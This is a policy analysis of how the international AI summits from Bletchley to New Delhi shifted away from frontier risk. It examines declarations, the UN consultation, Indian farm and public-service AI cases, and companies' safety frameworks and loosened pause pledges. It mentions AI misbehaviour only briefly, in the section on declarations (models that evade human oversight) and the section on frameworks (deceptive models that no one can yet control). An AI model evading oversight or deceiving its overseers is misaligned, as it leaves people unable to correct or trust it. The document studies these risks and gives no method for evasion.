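If a developer warned every government that criminals had found a way to use one of its models to break into the control systems of power stations, each government would need people who could understand the warning and judge whether it was true. It would also need technicians to find the vulnerable systems, the legal power to make operators repair them, and an emergency plan in case the repairs came too late. A country that lacks these capacities gains little from signing a declaration on frontier risk, and an attack that begins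 there may spread to countries that have them.

Segun and colleagues report that only 26.8% of the states measured showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. African countries have teams that respond to computer security incidents, but when the paper appeared in 2025, none of those teams had an office dedicated to AI safety. Segun and colleagues want an African AI Safety Institute and a yearly African Union forum on AI safety and security, both of which would have fitted easily into the Bletchley summit's programme.

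A second African proposal puts more weight on society's ability to cope when something goes wrong. The African Observatory on Responsible AI's *Submission to the UN call for written input* defines safety as building resilience into AI infrastructure and society, including by expanding traditional crisis response. At least three of the people consulted for the submission also co-wrote the paper with Segun and Adams, so the two documents are not independent. But the idea is sound, because a hospital network that can handle an ordinary epidemic is better prepared for an engineered one, whichever AI model helped to make it.

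"Capacity-building" also covers much that has little to do with containing risk. The Observatory asks for a global fund for computing power in the Global South and for programmes to teach the public about AI. A data centre that runs an advice service for farmers may be an excellent investment, but it does not help a government judge a dangerous model unless someone also trains people to do so. A country also becomes more exposed to risk if it adopts AI faster than it learns to check it. Aneja and Gupta criticise the UN for assuming that more access to AI is good in itself, and for listing opportunities and access before safety and human rights among the Dialogue's themes.

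A wide forum may nonetheless be able to make progress on capacity. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on the blog of the European Journal of International Law, three legal scholars reviewed statements that governments and groups of states made at the Dialogue. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights law, but the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. The scholars thought that universal access to AI, together with the ability to govern it, was the only recurring theme that could deliver commitments. They found very little in the statements about a forum for preventing AI from becoming a risk to peace or security.

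How much such commitments would reduce frontier risk depends on how the money is divided between access to AI and the ability to govern it. If most of it goes to chips and subscriptions, the capacity argument will have justified spending that does little for safety.

### The UN's consultation

The UN asked governments, companies, researchers and civil society what the Dialogue should cover, and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, according to ITU, and most other groups put safety first. More than 500 submissions asked for the process to continue after July.

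The form that respondents filled in affects what this ranking means. As the OECD's copy shows, respondents could choose up to four themes from a list of seven:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- capacity-building
- AI's social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications
- interoperability of governance approaches, meaning rules that work together across borders
- human rights
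- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open models

The question did not ask respondents to rank their choices, so the order of the themes presumably reflects how many respondents in each group chose each one. Someone who chose capacity could also choose safety. If 80 out of 100 governments chose capacity and 75 chose safety, capacity would come first, but at least 55 governments would have chosen both. ITU's announcement gives the order of the themes but not the margins, so the difference between governments and other respondents could be large or very small.

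The result supports the case for a wider agenda because governments sign the declarations, fund the institutions and decide whether to send a minister. A forum that ignored their most common priority would probably struggle to keep them involved.

In ITU's ranking of responses to the UN consultation, most types of respondent outside government chose safety. This weakens the case for a wider agenda, because its defenders often say that they speak for people whom the early summits left out. Aneja and Gupta report that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. ITU ranks the answers by type of respondent, not by region, so the ranking does not show what African or Asian civil society put first, and people who answer a UN consultation are not a representative sample. Still, the responses are hard to reconcile with the idea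 that only wealthy countries care about safety.

The result doesn't support returning the agenda to frontier risk either, because no theme on the list was called frontier risk. The OECD explained "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" by citing its principles on transparency, accountability and human oversight. The African Observatory wrote about deepfakes, elections and gender-based violence. Bryson (2026), in *Full response to the April 2026 UN Consultation*, asked the UN to put human accountability for AI and control of it first, and wanted "no nonsense" about AI itself as an existential threat. Many of the groups that signed the 2023 letter to Sunak could have chosen the safety theme without changing their views.

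Some groups that speak for the Global South wanted a narrower agenda, though not Bletchley's. The Global South Alliance's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) called for agreed "red lines" on uses of AI that pose unacceptable risks to human rights, democracy and society. Global Partners Digital (2026), a British digital rights organisation, and five partners from Latin America and Africa also asked for red lines, as part of a tightly defined agenda that would keep the Dialogue from becoming "another diffuse forum". These groups would object that Bletchley concentrated on the wrong thing, and a summit with seven themes would not satisfy them much better.

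The Dialogue opened with a report in which the UN's scientific panel warned that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of emerging agreement that the co-chairs drew from the two days of talks, and frontier risk is not among them. Two of the areas included capacity, the governments' first choice. The others were human rights, especially the protection of children, and the need for countries and institutions to govern AI together.

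## Whether the wider agenda produced work on public services and agriculture or mainly trade promotion

A third group of critics thinks the hosts in Paris and New Delhi used their summits to court investors and promote national AI companies, and neglected both the dangers of frontier models and people harmed by AI in daily life. These critics doubt that the new subjects received whatever attention frontier risk lost, which both sides of the argument about widening tend to assume.

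### The view that commerce displaced both subjects

In *India’s AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity*, Sinha (2026) argued that France and India had both run their summits as trade events, aimed above all at attracting private investment in domestic AI projects. Sinha had hoped the series would become something like the UN climate conferences, where governments negotiate from evidence and build on earlier promises. Sinha conceded that the New Delhi summit was already a big success at attracting money.

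Other observers had a similar impression. Staff from the Washington think tank Brookings attended the summit and described it in *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) as "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". In *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, Alanoca and Okolo (2026) thought it continued a shift that began in Paris, away from governance and safety and towards national AI champions.

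The United States, like the host, had commercial aims. According to Brookings, American officials promoted an export programme under which other countries would build "sovereign" AI on American chips, cloud services and models, with help from a volunteer corps and government finance. A foreign health ministry might well get a useful system this way, but the programme exists to sell American technology.

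The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, had expected much of this. A month before the summit, Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) wrote in *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* that countries in the Global South were "advertising their populations as a path to scale for AI companies". They feared that talk of AI for the public good would hide who profits from it, and they cited India's digital payments as a precedent. India promoted an open payment system as an alternative to big technology companies, but Google Pay and Walmart-owned PhonePe came to dominate it. The precedent is less damning because Indians still got a payment system that works.

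Human rights groups were more concerned with what the summits ignored. In *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices* (2026), Amnesty International said that world leaders praised India's technological progress and "papered over" the harm that surveillance and automated welfare had done there. Derechos Digitales (2026), a Latin American digital rights group, objected to cooperation that promotes rapid deployment and avoids questions of limits, responsibilities and remedies.

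These critics are less independent than they look. Alanoca and Okolo rely on Sinha for the claim that rights and accountability got little room on the programme. Sinha in turn relies on an analysis by the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian group. JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* reported that the group thought the summit promised "little more than spectacle". By contrast, the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, rights groups and academics, said that a year of talks with the Indian government had made the summit more open to civil society. It also said it had helped to shape voluntary commitments on multilingual AI.

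Nobody disputes that the New Delhi summit produced many deals, but it is harder to establish whether they displaced other work, because a summit can host a trade fair and also do useful work on hospitals. Critics who say the summit was mainly trade promotion would be wrong, or at least overstating their case, if the sessions on farming and public services had led to working systems that people use.

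### What New Delhi's working groups produced

India divided the summit's work among seven groups, in which more than 100 countries took part, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

| Working group | Subject | Main output |
|---|---|---|
| Human capital | Skills and changes in work | Guiding principles on reskilling |
| Inclusion for social empowerment | AI designed for neglected communities | Alliance for Advancing Inclusion Through AI |
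| Safe and trusted AI | Transparency, accountability and shared safeguards | Framework for a Trusted AI Commons, a shared store of testing resources |
| Science | Research shared across countries | Network of AI for Science Institutions |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Energy and resource use | Guiding principles on efficient AI |
| Democratising AI resources | Access to computing power and data | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
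| Economic growth and social good | Uses in farming, health, education and courts | Global AI Impact Commons, an online collection of AI projects |

Most of this is text. IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, the official list of results, has twelve items, and judging by their titles, most are principles, frameworks, commitments or networks. In the version of the summit declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, the endorsing governments "take note" of the charter and the Impact Commons as voluntary but do not adopt them.

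The Impact Commons comes closest to a shared tool. It opened with more than 80 accounts of AI projects from over 30 countries, according to Lokmat Times' *India AI Impact Summit 2026 concludes with landmark global declarations*. Each account follows the same format and lists the project's results, its partners and the money and staff it needs, so that officials elsewhere can judge whether to copy it. One entry covers Adalat AI, a system for Indian courtrooms. African courts, which share India's common-law history, are now piloting it. *For People, Planet, and Progress*, Carnegie India's review of the summit (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), discusses the case with approval but does not say that the Commons led to the African pilots. The review warns that the Commons still needs a permanent institution, stable funding and someone to check and update the entries.

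India also published casebooks of AI projects in six fields, each with a partner such as the World Health Organization or UN Women. Shikha Dahiya, an official at India's technology ministry, hoped the casebooks would guide future policy on health and education, according to Organiser's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). Whether they should guide policy depends on the quality of their evidence.

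The agriculture casebook, which IndiaAI produced with the Maharashtra state government and other partners, contains 26 cases. A committee chose them from 257 eligible entries, of which 233 came from India, including 88 from Maharashtra. It sensibly excluded mere ideas and projects that lacked measurable results. But a disclaimer makes the submitting authors solely responsible for the accuracy of their figures, and some of the figures are hard to believe. MapMyCrop, which advises sugarcane growers using satellite images, wrote that average yields were 98–148 tonnes per hectare, against an achievable 221–358. It then reported exactly the achievable range as its farmers' actual harvest. The company called this an improvement of more than 57%, though the midpoint of the higher range is 135% above that of the lower one. It mentioned no comparison group.

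Choosing only successes makes this problem worse. If none of the 257 projects had any effect and each compared this year's harvest with last year's, about half would still report an increase because of weather or luck. The committee could fill a casebook with 26 of them and have about 100 left over. Some of the 26 chosen projects probably do help farmers, but a minister could not tell which from the yields they report.

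Thirteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and the Indian developer Sarvam AI, voluntarily promised to publish anonymous, aggregated information about how people use their models, and to test the models better in neglected languages and cultural settings. The first promise met a request that India's organisers had made before the summit, though Anthropic had already published a report on usage in September 2025, which Deshmukh and colleagues cite. The second promise seems more likely to change what companies do.

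### Money for infrastructure and money for public uses

The sums announced for infrastructure were far larger than any announced for farms or public services. Reliance Industries pledged $110 billion over seven years and Adani Enterprises $100 billion by 2035. These two pledges alone account for the "over $200 billion" that officials reported for the whole summit.

Some of the investment announced at the summit was not new. Singh and colleagues count Google's $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam among the summit's announcements, but the Press Information Bureau had already listed it on 8 February, eight days before the summit opened. Companies can use a summit to repeat or bring forward announcements they would have made anyway, so the total overstates how much investment the summit caused.

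The largest promise with an obvious public use was Google's plan to train 20 million civil servants and support 11 million students. Lokmat Times gave no sum for it. India's national budget for 2026–27 proposed Bharat-VISTAAR, a multilingual platform for advising farmers, but the government would presumably have proposed it even if no foreign delegations had come.

Public computing power falls between the two kinds of spending. The Indian government already offered researchers and start-ups more than 38,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, at less than half the usual world price. It promised 20,000 more within weeks and set a target of 100,000 by the end of 2026. The plan had an owner, public money and a date, which is more than most of the working groups' outputs had. Even so, the promised 20,000 would have left India about 42,000 short of its target.

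The gap between $200 billion and almost nothing suggests that the summit was good at giving companies a place to announce their planned spending. It does not show that data centres took money from clinics, since Reliance would not have spent its $110 billion on welfare offices if the summit had discussed welfare more.

Some of this investment may also harm the farmers the summit celebrated. Singh and colleagues cite an estimate that Indian data centres will use 358 billion litres of water in 2030, up from 150 billion in 2025. If the centres draw on groundwater or municipal supplies, they could compete with farms and households for water. The summit's principles on efficient AI address this, but they are voluntary.

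### Monsoon forecasts for 38 million farmers

The best-documented agricultural case is India's monsoon forecasts for farmers, which began before the New Delhi summit and do not appear among the titles in the summit's agriculture casebook. In the summer of 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent text messages to 38 million farmers in 13 states, forecasting when the rains would reach them. Farmers need to know this because seeds they sow after the first rain may die if a long dry spell follows.

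The system combines two AI weather models, one from Google and one from a European intergovernmental weather centre, with a statistical model based on past rainfall, according to *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026). None of these is frontier AI, since they only predict weather.

The statistical model estimates what a sensible farmer would expect without a forecast, taking into account that the farmer can see whether the rains have started. For an area at about 18 degrees north where the rains have not come by 26 June, the model gives a 42% chance that they will start in the next week. The dates from past years alone would give a 9% chance, because in most years the rains would have started already.

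To be useful, the AI has to beat this harder standard, which it did not always do on its own. Google's model was overconfident, and even after the researchers corrected for this, the statistical model did better on some measures at longer range. Only the combined forecast was consistently better than what farmers could already work out, so the researchers sent that one out.

They measured accuracy partly with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the rains began that week, 0 if they did not). Lower scores are better. If the rains began, a 70% forecast scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 and a 40% forecast scores 0.36. They tested the combined system on each year from 2000 to 2024, using a model trained on the other years. Its score one week ahead was about 15% better than that of the farmer's own expectations. The advantage shrank for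 forecasts further ahead but lasted for four weeks.

In 2025 the forecasts were about 20% better than simple historical averages. That figure overstates the system's skill a little, because the monsoon stalled for almost three weeks, which made the averages unusually inaccurate. But the system did predict the stall, and the researchers had archived each forecast publicly when they made it, so nobody could have adjusted them afterwards.

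An accurate forecast helps only if farmers read and act on it. In an earlier experiment with a different forecast, described in *Long-Range Forecasts As Climate Adaptation*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues randomly assigned 250 villages to receive a monsoon forecast, an offer of insurance or neither. The villages were in the state of Telangana, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*. Farmers who got better news than they had expected planted more land and spent more on it, and some made higher profits. Those who got worse news planted considerably less.

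The effect on the 38 million farmers is less certain. When the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth's *Artificial Intelligence Is Helping Indian Farmers Adapt to Climate Change* was published, the researchers still planned to survey how many farmers had read the messages and changed their behaviour. One of them, the economist Michael Kremer, estimated that such forecasts probably earn farmers more than $100 for each dollar the government spends, but this is a projection rather than a result from the 2025 programme. A premature forecast can also kill seedlings and force farmers to sow again, as the plant scientist Arun Shanker warned in *India’s AI monsoon predictions inspire investment*.

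Aitken and colleagues argue that researchers should check whether farmers change their decisions rather than rely on one season's yields or profits. Suppose a forecast gives a 30% chance of drought and a farmer buys drought-tolerant seed that yields less in a normal year. If the drought doesn't come, the harvest is smaller than it would have been with ordinary seed, even though the farmer was right to be careful. This weakens the agriculture casebook's evidence, since several entries rely mainly on higher yields.

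The agriculture ministry ran the programme, with some money from AIM for Scale, an initiative funded by the Gates Foundation and the United Arab Emirates. The Chicago researchers also started working with Bangladesh, Chile, Ethiopia, Kenya and Nigeria, and planned to add 10 countries in 2026 and 15 in 2027. This shows that governments can do good work on AI in agriculture, but India had the forecasts running months before it hosted a summit.

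### Public services, with and without evidence

The Press Information Bureau highlighted Kisan e-Mitra among public services. This chatbot uses 11 regional languages to answer farmers' spoken questions about a government income-support scheme. It handles more than 20,000 questions a day and had answered over 9.5 million by February 2026. The bureau did not say how many people had asked these questions or describe any evaluation of the chatbot.

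A count of questions is weak evidence that a service works. A farmer who asks ten times about a missing payment and gives up adds more to the total than one who asks once and has the problem solved. A proper evaluation could compare how quickly missing payments reach people in districts that get the chatbot first and in districts that get it later. The government already keeps records of who gets paid, so this might not cost much.

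The reach of another farm service was overstated at the summit. Maharashtra launched MahaVISTAAR, an AI adviser on crops and livestock, in May 2025. Bizz Buzz's *AI changing farming scenario; Cows wear smart belts* (2026) reported that an official at the summit said it had given personalised advice to 2.2 million farmers. The agriculture casebook gives 2.2 million as the number of downloads. It lists just over 400,000 active users, or 18% of downloads, and about 1.5 million questions answered, which is fewer than one per download. Hundreds of thousands of users is still a real achievement for a service less than a year old.

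The clearest documented failure is in Telangana, the same state where Burlig and colleagues ran their experiment. Amnesty International reported in 2024 that an automated system there had excluded thousands of people from help with food, income and housing. In 2021 it had also investigated police use of facial recognition in Hyderabad, the state capital. The welfare case closely resembles Kamala Harris's example of the faulty healthcare algorithm.

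The Telangana system is the kind of deployment concern a wider agenda should handle well. New Delhi's casebooks did not cover it because the organisers asked for successes. Singh and colleagues suggest that the Impact Commons should also include projects that failed, caused harm or closed. An official about to buy a system to check welfare claims would probably learn more from Telangana than from another account of a popular chatbot.

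The summit showcased some of the services described here but did not create any of them. The monsoon forecasts, Kisan e-Mitra and MahaVISTAAR all existed before it. The summit did produce the casebooks, the Impact Commons and the companies' promises, and showcasing a good system can be valuable if it leads someone to copy it.

A summit can also create an institution that keeps working after the summit ends. France used the Paris summit to launch Current AI, a partnership to fund AI in the public interest. A year later in New Delhi, Current AI and an Indian government language programme demonstrated a handheld device that recognises objects and answers spoken questions about them in several languages. The device was only a prototype, but it was designed for people with a particular need.

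### A test of whether the work is grounded

Defenders of the wider agenda often say that it grounds the discussion of AI in how people use it. Four conditions would make that claim possible to check:

- It is clear who uses the system, and someone counts those people rather than downloads or questions.
- Someone measures what changed for them, compared with what would probably have happened otherwise.
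- A named organisation has the money to keep the work going.
- Someone reports on it by a set date, including on what went wrong.

The table applies these conditions to the main examples, using what their owners and reviewers have reported.

| Work | Users | Measured outcome | Owner and money | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monsoon forecasts, 2025 | 38 million recipients | Accuracy measured; effect on these farmers still to be surveyed | Agriculture ministry; partly AIM for Scale | Surveys and expansion to other countries planned |
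| Kisan e-Mitra | Questions counted, not people | None reported | Indian government | No evaluation reported |
| MahaVISTAAR | About 400,000 active | None with a comparison group | Maharashtra government | Continuing service |
| Global AI Impact Commons | None reported | None reported for the Commons itself | No permanent institution or stable funding | No date reported |
| Companies' usage and language promises | Policymakers and speakers of neglected languages | None reported | 13 companies | No date reported |
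| Reliance and Adani pledges | None named | None | $210 billion between them | Seven years; 2035 |

The monsoon forecasts are the best example of work on public services and agriculture, but they did not come from the summit. The investment pledges have money and dates but no named users. The Impact Commons was meant for public uses, but it has neither secure funding nor a permanent home. The critics are therefore largely right that the firm commitments were in investment.

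Critics have less evidence that trade promotion displaced work on public services and agriculture. A summit has no budget of its own for clinics or farm advice, which ministries and donors normally fund through slower channels. The New Delhi summit might have produced the same principles and casebooks without investors present, or fewer if ministers came partly for the deals.

The test is also rather strict for work less than a year old. A farm project needs at least one season to show results, and the Impact Commons could still find a host before the Geneva summit in June 2027. By late 2026, however, most of what had clearly been delivered was casebooks, charters and project descriptions.

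The time that the New Delhi summit took from frontier risk seems to have produced mostly catalogues and voluntary principles. Many people would consider the exchange fair if it had produced more programmes like the monsoon forecasts. As it was, someone who cares only about farmers and patients would have lost fairly little if the summit had spent some of that time on frontier risk instead.

### AI for Good in July 2026

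The UN's AI for Good summit in Geneva is devoted to practical uses, so it should do better on this test. Its main announcement in July 2026 was a Global Commission. According to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, the commission has more than 40 members. They include heads of state, UN leaders and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and ZTE, but nobody from civil society or universities. Critics objected to this in an open letter.

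The commission is supposed to expand access to AI, build trust and narrow digital divides. It is aimed at the 2.2 billion people who remain offline, but Stokel-Walker reported no budget, target or deadline for connecting them. It is modelled on the Broadband Commission, which two UN agencies set up in 2010. After 15 years of that commission's advocacy, a quarter of the world's population is still offline. More people might be offline without it, so this figure does not show that it failed. Because its effect is hard to judge, the new commission would need to state in advance what difference it expects to make, and for whom.

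Critics also complained about commercial influence at the AI for Good summit. Giulio Coppi of the digital rights group Access Now said participants had spent the week listening to what industry thinks "good" means. Alanoca and Okolo had already noted that almost half of the speakers at the 2025 event came from technology companies. AI for Good has never focused on frontier risk, so its reliance on companies cannot result from moving away from that subject.

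It was clearer who was responsible for the less prominent work on technical standards. In March 2025 the ITU, which runs the event, adopted a standard for benchmarking foundation models, the general-purpose models on which developers build other products. A Chinese state-backed academy leads an initiative, launched in July 2026, to turn the standard into a testing system that different countries can share. If someone writes suitable tests for each purpose, the system might help a ministry choose a model for its clinics or help a government check whether a model could assist with cyberattacks. Arnaud Taddei, who chairs the ITU's study group on security, complained from the stage that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is.

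## What happened to frontier risk in declarations, company commitments and standing bodies

Governments described frontier risk in detail in their declarations of 2023 and 2024, but had stopped doing so by February 2026, as the agenda widened. By then, though, more companies had published plans for managing it, and several public bodies were studying it or testing models for it.

### The summit declarations

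The New Delhi declaration contains neither "risk" nor "safety", as Anda Bologa wrote for CEPA, a think tank that studies European policy. The counts in the table come from texts published by the UK government, the Australian government, the Prime Minister of Canada and the Embassy of India in Belgrade. The counts include longer forms such as "risk-based" but leave out titles and lists of signatories. Seoul has two rows because leaders and ministers agreed separate texts.

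| Text | Approximate length in words | "risk" | "safety" | "frontier" | "human rights" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 1,135 | 18 | 12 | 8 | 3 |
| Seoul leaders, May 2024 | 680 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 1,750 | 22 | 21 | 13 | 2 |
| Paris, February 2025 | 800 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 915 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The counts look more like a sudden drop in attention to safety between Seoul and Paris than the gradual shift Bologa describes. The Seoul leaders' text was already broad and fairly vague, but the ministers there used "frontier" more often than governments had at Bletchley, and wrote more about safety than about innovation and inclusivity combined. The Paris statement, nine months later, did not use the word "frontier".

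The term "human rights" was still in the Paris declaration but is not in the New Delhi one. Fairness, bias, privacy and accountability, which governments at Bletchley had listed among the issues to address, are also missing from the New Delhi text. Governments dropped both frontier risk and the harms that worry patients and welfare claimants, and wrote about access, adoption and growth instead. This better fits the view that commerce displaced both subjects than the view that one kind of harm crowded out the other.

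Word counts are a crude measure. One of the ministers' 21 uses of "safety" comes from the phrase "social safety nets", and two of the four in Paris come from a sentence praising earlier summits. Governments can also raise a subject in other words. New Delhi's endorsers agreed that it was important to understand AI's "potential security aspects" better, a phrase that could cover help with weapons or only the hacking of chatbots. Word counts also don't measure how much governments committed to. At Bletchley, they used "risk" 18 times without agreeing on any limit to it.

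It is more useful to compare the harms that governments named and what they promised to do about them.

| Text | Severe harms named | Promises on frontier risk | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | Misuse and loss of control, with "catastrophic" harm possible; special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology | Identify risks together; build national policies based on risk; support a research network | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand later |
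| Seoul leaders | None | Develop a network of AI safety institutes | 10 countries and the EU |
| Seoul ministers | Chemical and biological weapons; models that evade human oversight | Aim to propose risk thresholds before Paris; work together on testing guidelines | 27 countries and the EU |
| Paris | None | None; governments noted the earlier voluntary commitments | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission |
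| New Delhi | None | None; governments recognised a voluntary store of testing tools | 89 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund |

Governments promised to address only one risk in Paris, the risk to "information integrity", or roughly the reliability of what people read and see. That problem is real but not specific to frontier models, since much older and simpler models can flood a website with false stories.

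The United States and Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration after refusing to sign the Paris statement. Frontier risk cannot explain the change, because neither text contained anything substantial about it. The New Delhi declaration did leave out human rights, gender equality and the planned UN dialogue on AI, all of which were in the Paris statement. Britain's endorsement is odd because it had complained that the Paris statement did too little on national security, which the New Delhi declaration does not mention.

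CEPA says the declaration drew so many endorsers because it created no hard expectations about testing, disclosure or liability. This seems right. A government gave up nothing by endorsing it, so American support is weak evidence that a broad agenda can bring Washington into an agreement on frontier risk.

The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised draft sent to European delegations on 10 February, six days before the New Delhi summit opened. It already lacked both words and is nearly identical to the final text, so the crowded agenda at the summit itself did not cause the omission. An earlier draft may have contained them. If a shortage of time was the cause, the negotiators ran short in the months before the summit, rather than the leaders during it.

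### What companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies made the Seoul commitments in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, explaining how it would measure and manage severe risks from its models. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each framework would set out when a risk becomes intolerable and what the company would do to keep risks below that level. A company that could not do so would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

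Four more companies signed later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. METR also keeps a running list of published frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, it listed frameworks from 11 of the 20 signatories. Nvidia had published one by December, bringing the total to 12. Of the other eight, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, and six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu.

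The Seoul summit did not prompt all 12 frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted theirs before it, and Ritchie and colleagues note that the summit's commitments drew on them. The summit can therefore account for at most eight of the 11 frameworks that existed in March 2025, which is still a good result for a voluntary promise with a nine-month deadline.

Only one more company published in the rest of 2025. The deadline may have lost its effect once it passed because nobody followed up. But the companies that missed it may have been the least willing to publish, in which case reminders from the Paris organisers would have achieved little.

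Whether a company published a framework seems to depend a good deal on where it is based. Nine of the 11 American signatories had published one by December 2025, compared with three of the nine from other countries. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that none of the three Chinese signatories had done so. American companies face journalists, investors and state legislators at home who ask about safety. Signatories were less likely to publish a framework where such pressure is weak, which is where a summit could have added the most.

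The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine large developers, seven of which had signed the Seoul commitments. By July 2026, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had still not published a framework. Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, had welcomed the commitments when they were announced, and in October 2025 he signed a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's most important developers, never signed the Seoul commitments.

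Mistral may have a framework that it has not published. It has signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories to supply one to the European Commission's AI Office, so European officials may have seen it.

The law now requires part of what companies promised voluntarily in Seoul. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) explains that California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. This makes the frameworks harder to ignore, but it may also make them vaguer, because a company that can be fined for breaking its framework has a reason to write one that is hard to break.

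### What the frameworks contain

Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median for the real frameworks. So most companies could improve a great deal by adopting rules that competitors already have, without waiting for new research.

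The widest gap was in governance. At least half of the companies scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, and seven of the 12 scored zero for internal audits. Banks ordinarily have both, so companies have less excuse for lacking them than for lacking a reliable method of controlling a deceptive model, which nobody has yet invented.

The scores measure what companies wrote, not what they did, so a careful company with a short document would score badly. The standard is also demanding, since aviation had decades of accidents to learn from. One of the assessors, Siméon Campos, had already criticised the Paris summit for neglecting the Seoul commitments, but the team published its reasons for all 780 scores, so others can check them.

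The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. It had a panel of seven experts grade the companies using evidence on 37 indicators. No company got more than a C+ overall. Grades for safety frameworks ranged from B− for Anthropic to F for DeepSeek and Mistral. The panel thought that OpenAI's leaders had too much freedom to override the company's safety advisers, and that xAI's thresholds in effect committed it to nothing.

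More worryingly, the panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model became too dangerous. Anthropic changed its pledge in version 3.0 of its policy, which METR dates to February 2026. Instead of committing to pause, the company now said it would consider doing so depending on what its competitors did.

The Seoul commitments contain no such exception for competitors. If two developers each promise to pause only when the other does, both can pass a threshold and keep training without breaking that promise. Stopping alone may only hand the lead to a less careful developer, but that was equally true when the companies signed in May 2024.

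### The thresholds that governments promised

Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration contains the risk thresholds that ministers in Seoul had hoped to propose. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024) described the ministers' plan as the first agreement to develop shared thresholds for frontier AI, but their own text expressed only an "ambition" to have proposals ready by a set date. Still, governments at the other summits in the series set no goal on frontier risk with both a specific subject and a date.

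The companies' own thresholds do not fill the gap. Stelling and colleagues argue that a proper threshold starts with a risk tolerance, the highest probability of a given harm that a company will accept. A company might decide, for example, that a model may add no more than a one-in-a-million chance each year of an attack that kills 1,000 people. It would then choose a measurable warning sign, such as a given improvement in a novice's success at a laboratory task when using the model, and state how strong its safeguards must be once that sign appears. If it could not make them strong enough, it would stop.

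Every company scored below 25% for defining its risk tolerance. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. The Future of Life Institute found the same weakness in 2026. It also found that none of the nine companies had run trials to measure how much its flagship model helps people do dangerous tasks. Without such trials, a company would have no number for the warning sign in the example.

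A shared threshold would matter more now than in 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they support the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop together on terms that everyone can verify. They have not said what would trigger such a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Governments promised in Seoul to work on the trigger, but the meetings best placed to arrange a coordinated pause stopped discussing the details.

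### The promises made in New Delhi

The 13 companies' promises in New Delhi, on usage data and neglected languages, relate only indirectly to frontier risk. They do not require a company to measure the risk of a weapon or a cyberattack, and they set no point at which a company must stop.

They also lack a deadline, so a company that has published no usage data by the end of 2026 can say it still intends to. The frameworks were due by February 2025, and anyone could then check which companies had broken their word by looking for a framework on their websites.

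The New Delhi promises did not cancel the earlier ones made in Seoul, and a company can keep both. But the organisers passed up a chance to ask the signatories about the Seoul promises. Mistral would have been a natural company to ask, as would the four companies that were loosening their pledges to pause.

### The scientific report and the safety institutes

Some of the work that governments began at Bletchley and Seoul continued without help from later declarations. The clearest case is the scientific report commissioned at Bletchley. Yoshua Bengio's team produced an interim version for Seoul and a full edition for Paris, but governments did not mention the report in their Paris statement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) appeared in the month of the New Delhi summit, and governments did not mention that edition either.

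The 2026 edition cites more than 1,100 sources, including several company frameworks, METR's comparison of them and the study by Stelling and colleagues. So Bengio's team was following the Seoul commitments closely when the summits' hosts were not. The report cannot make companies publish anything, but officials can use it to start asking them hard questions.

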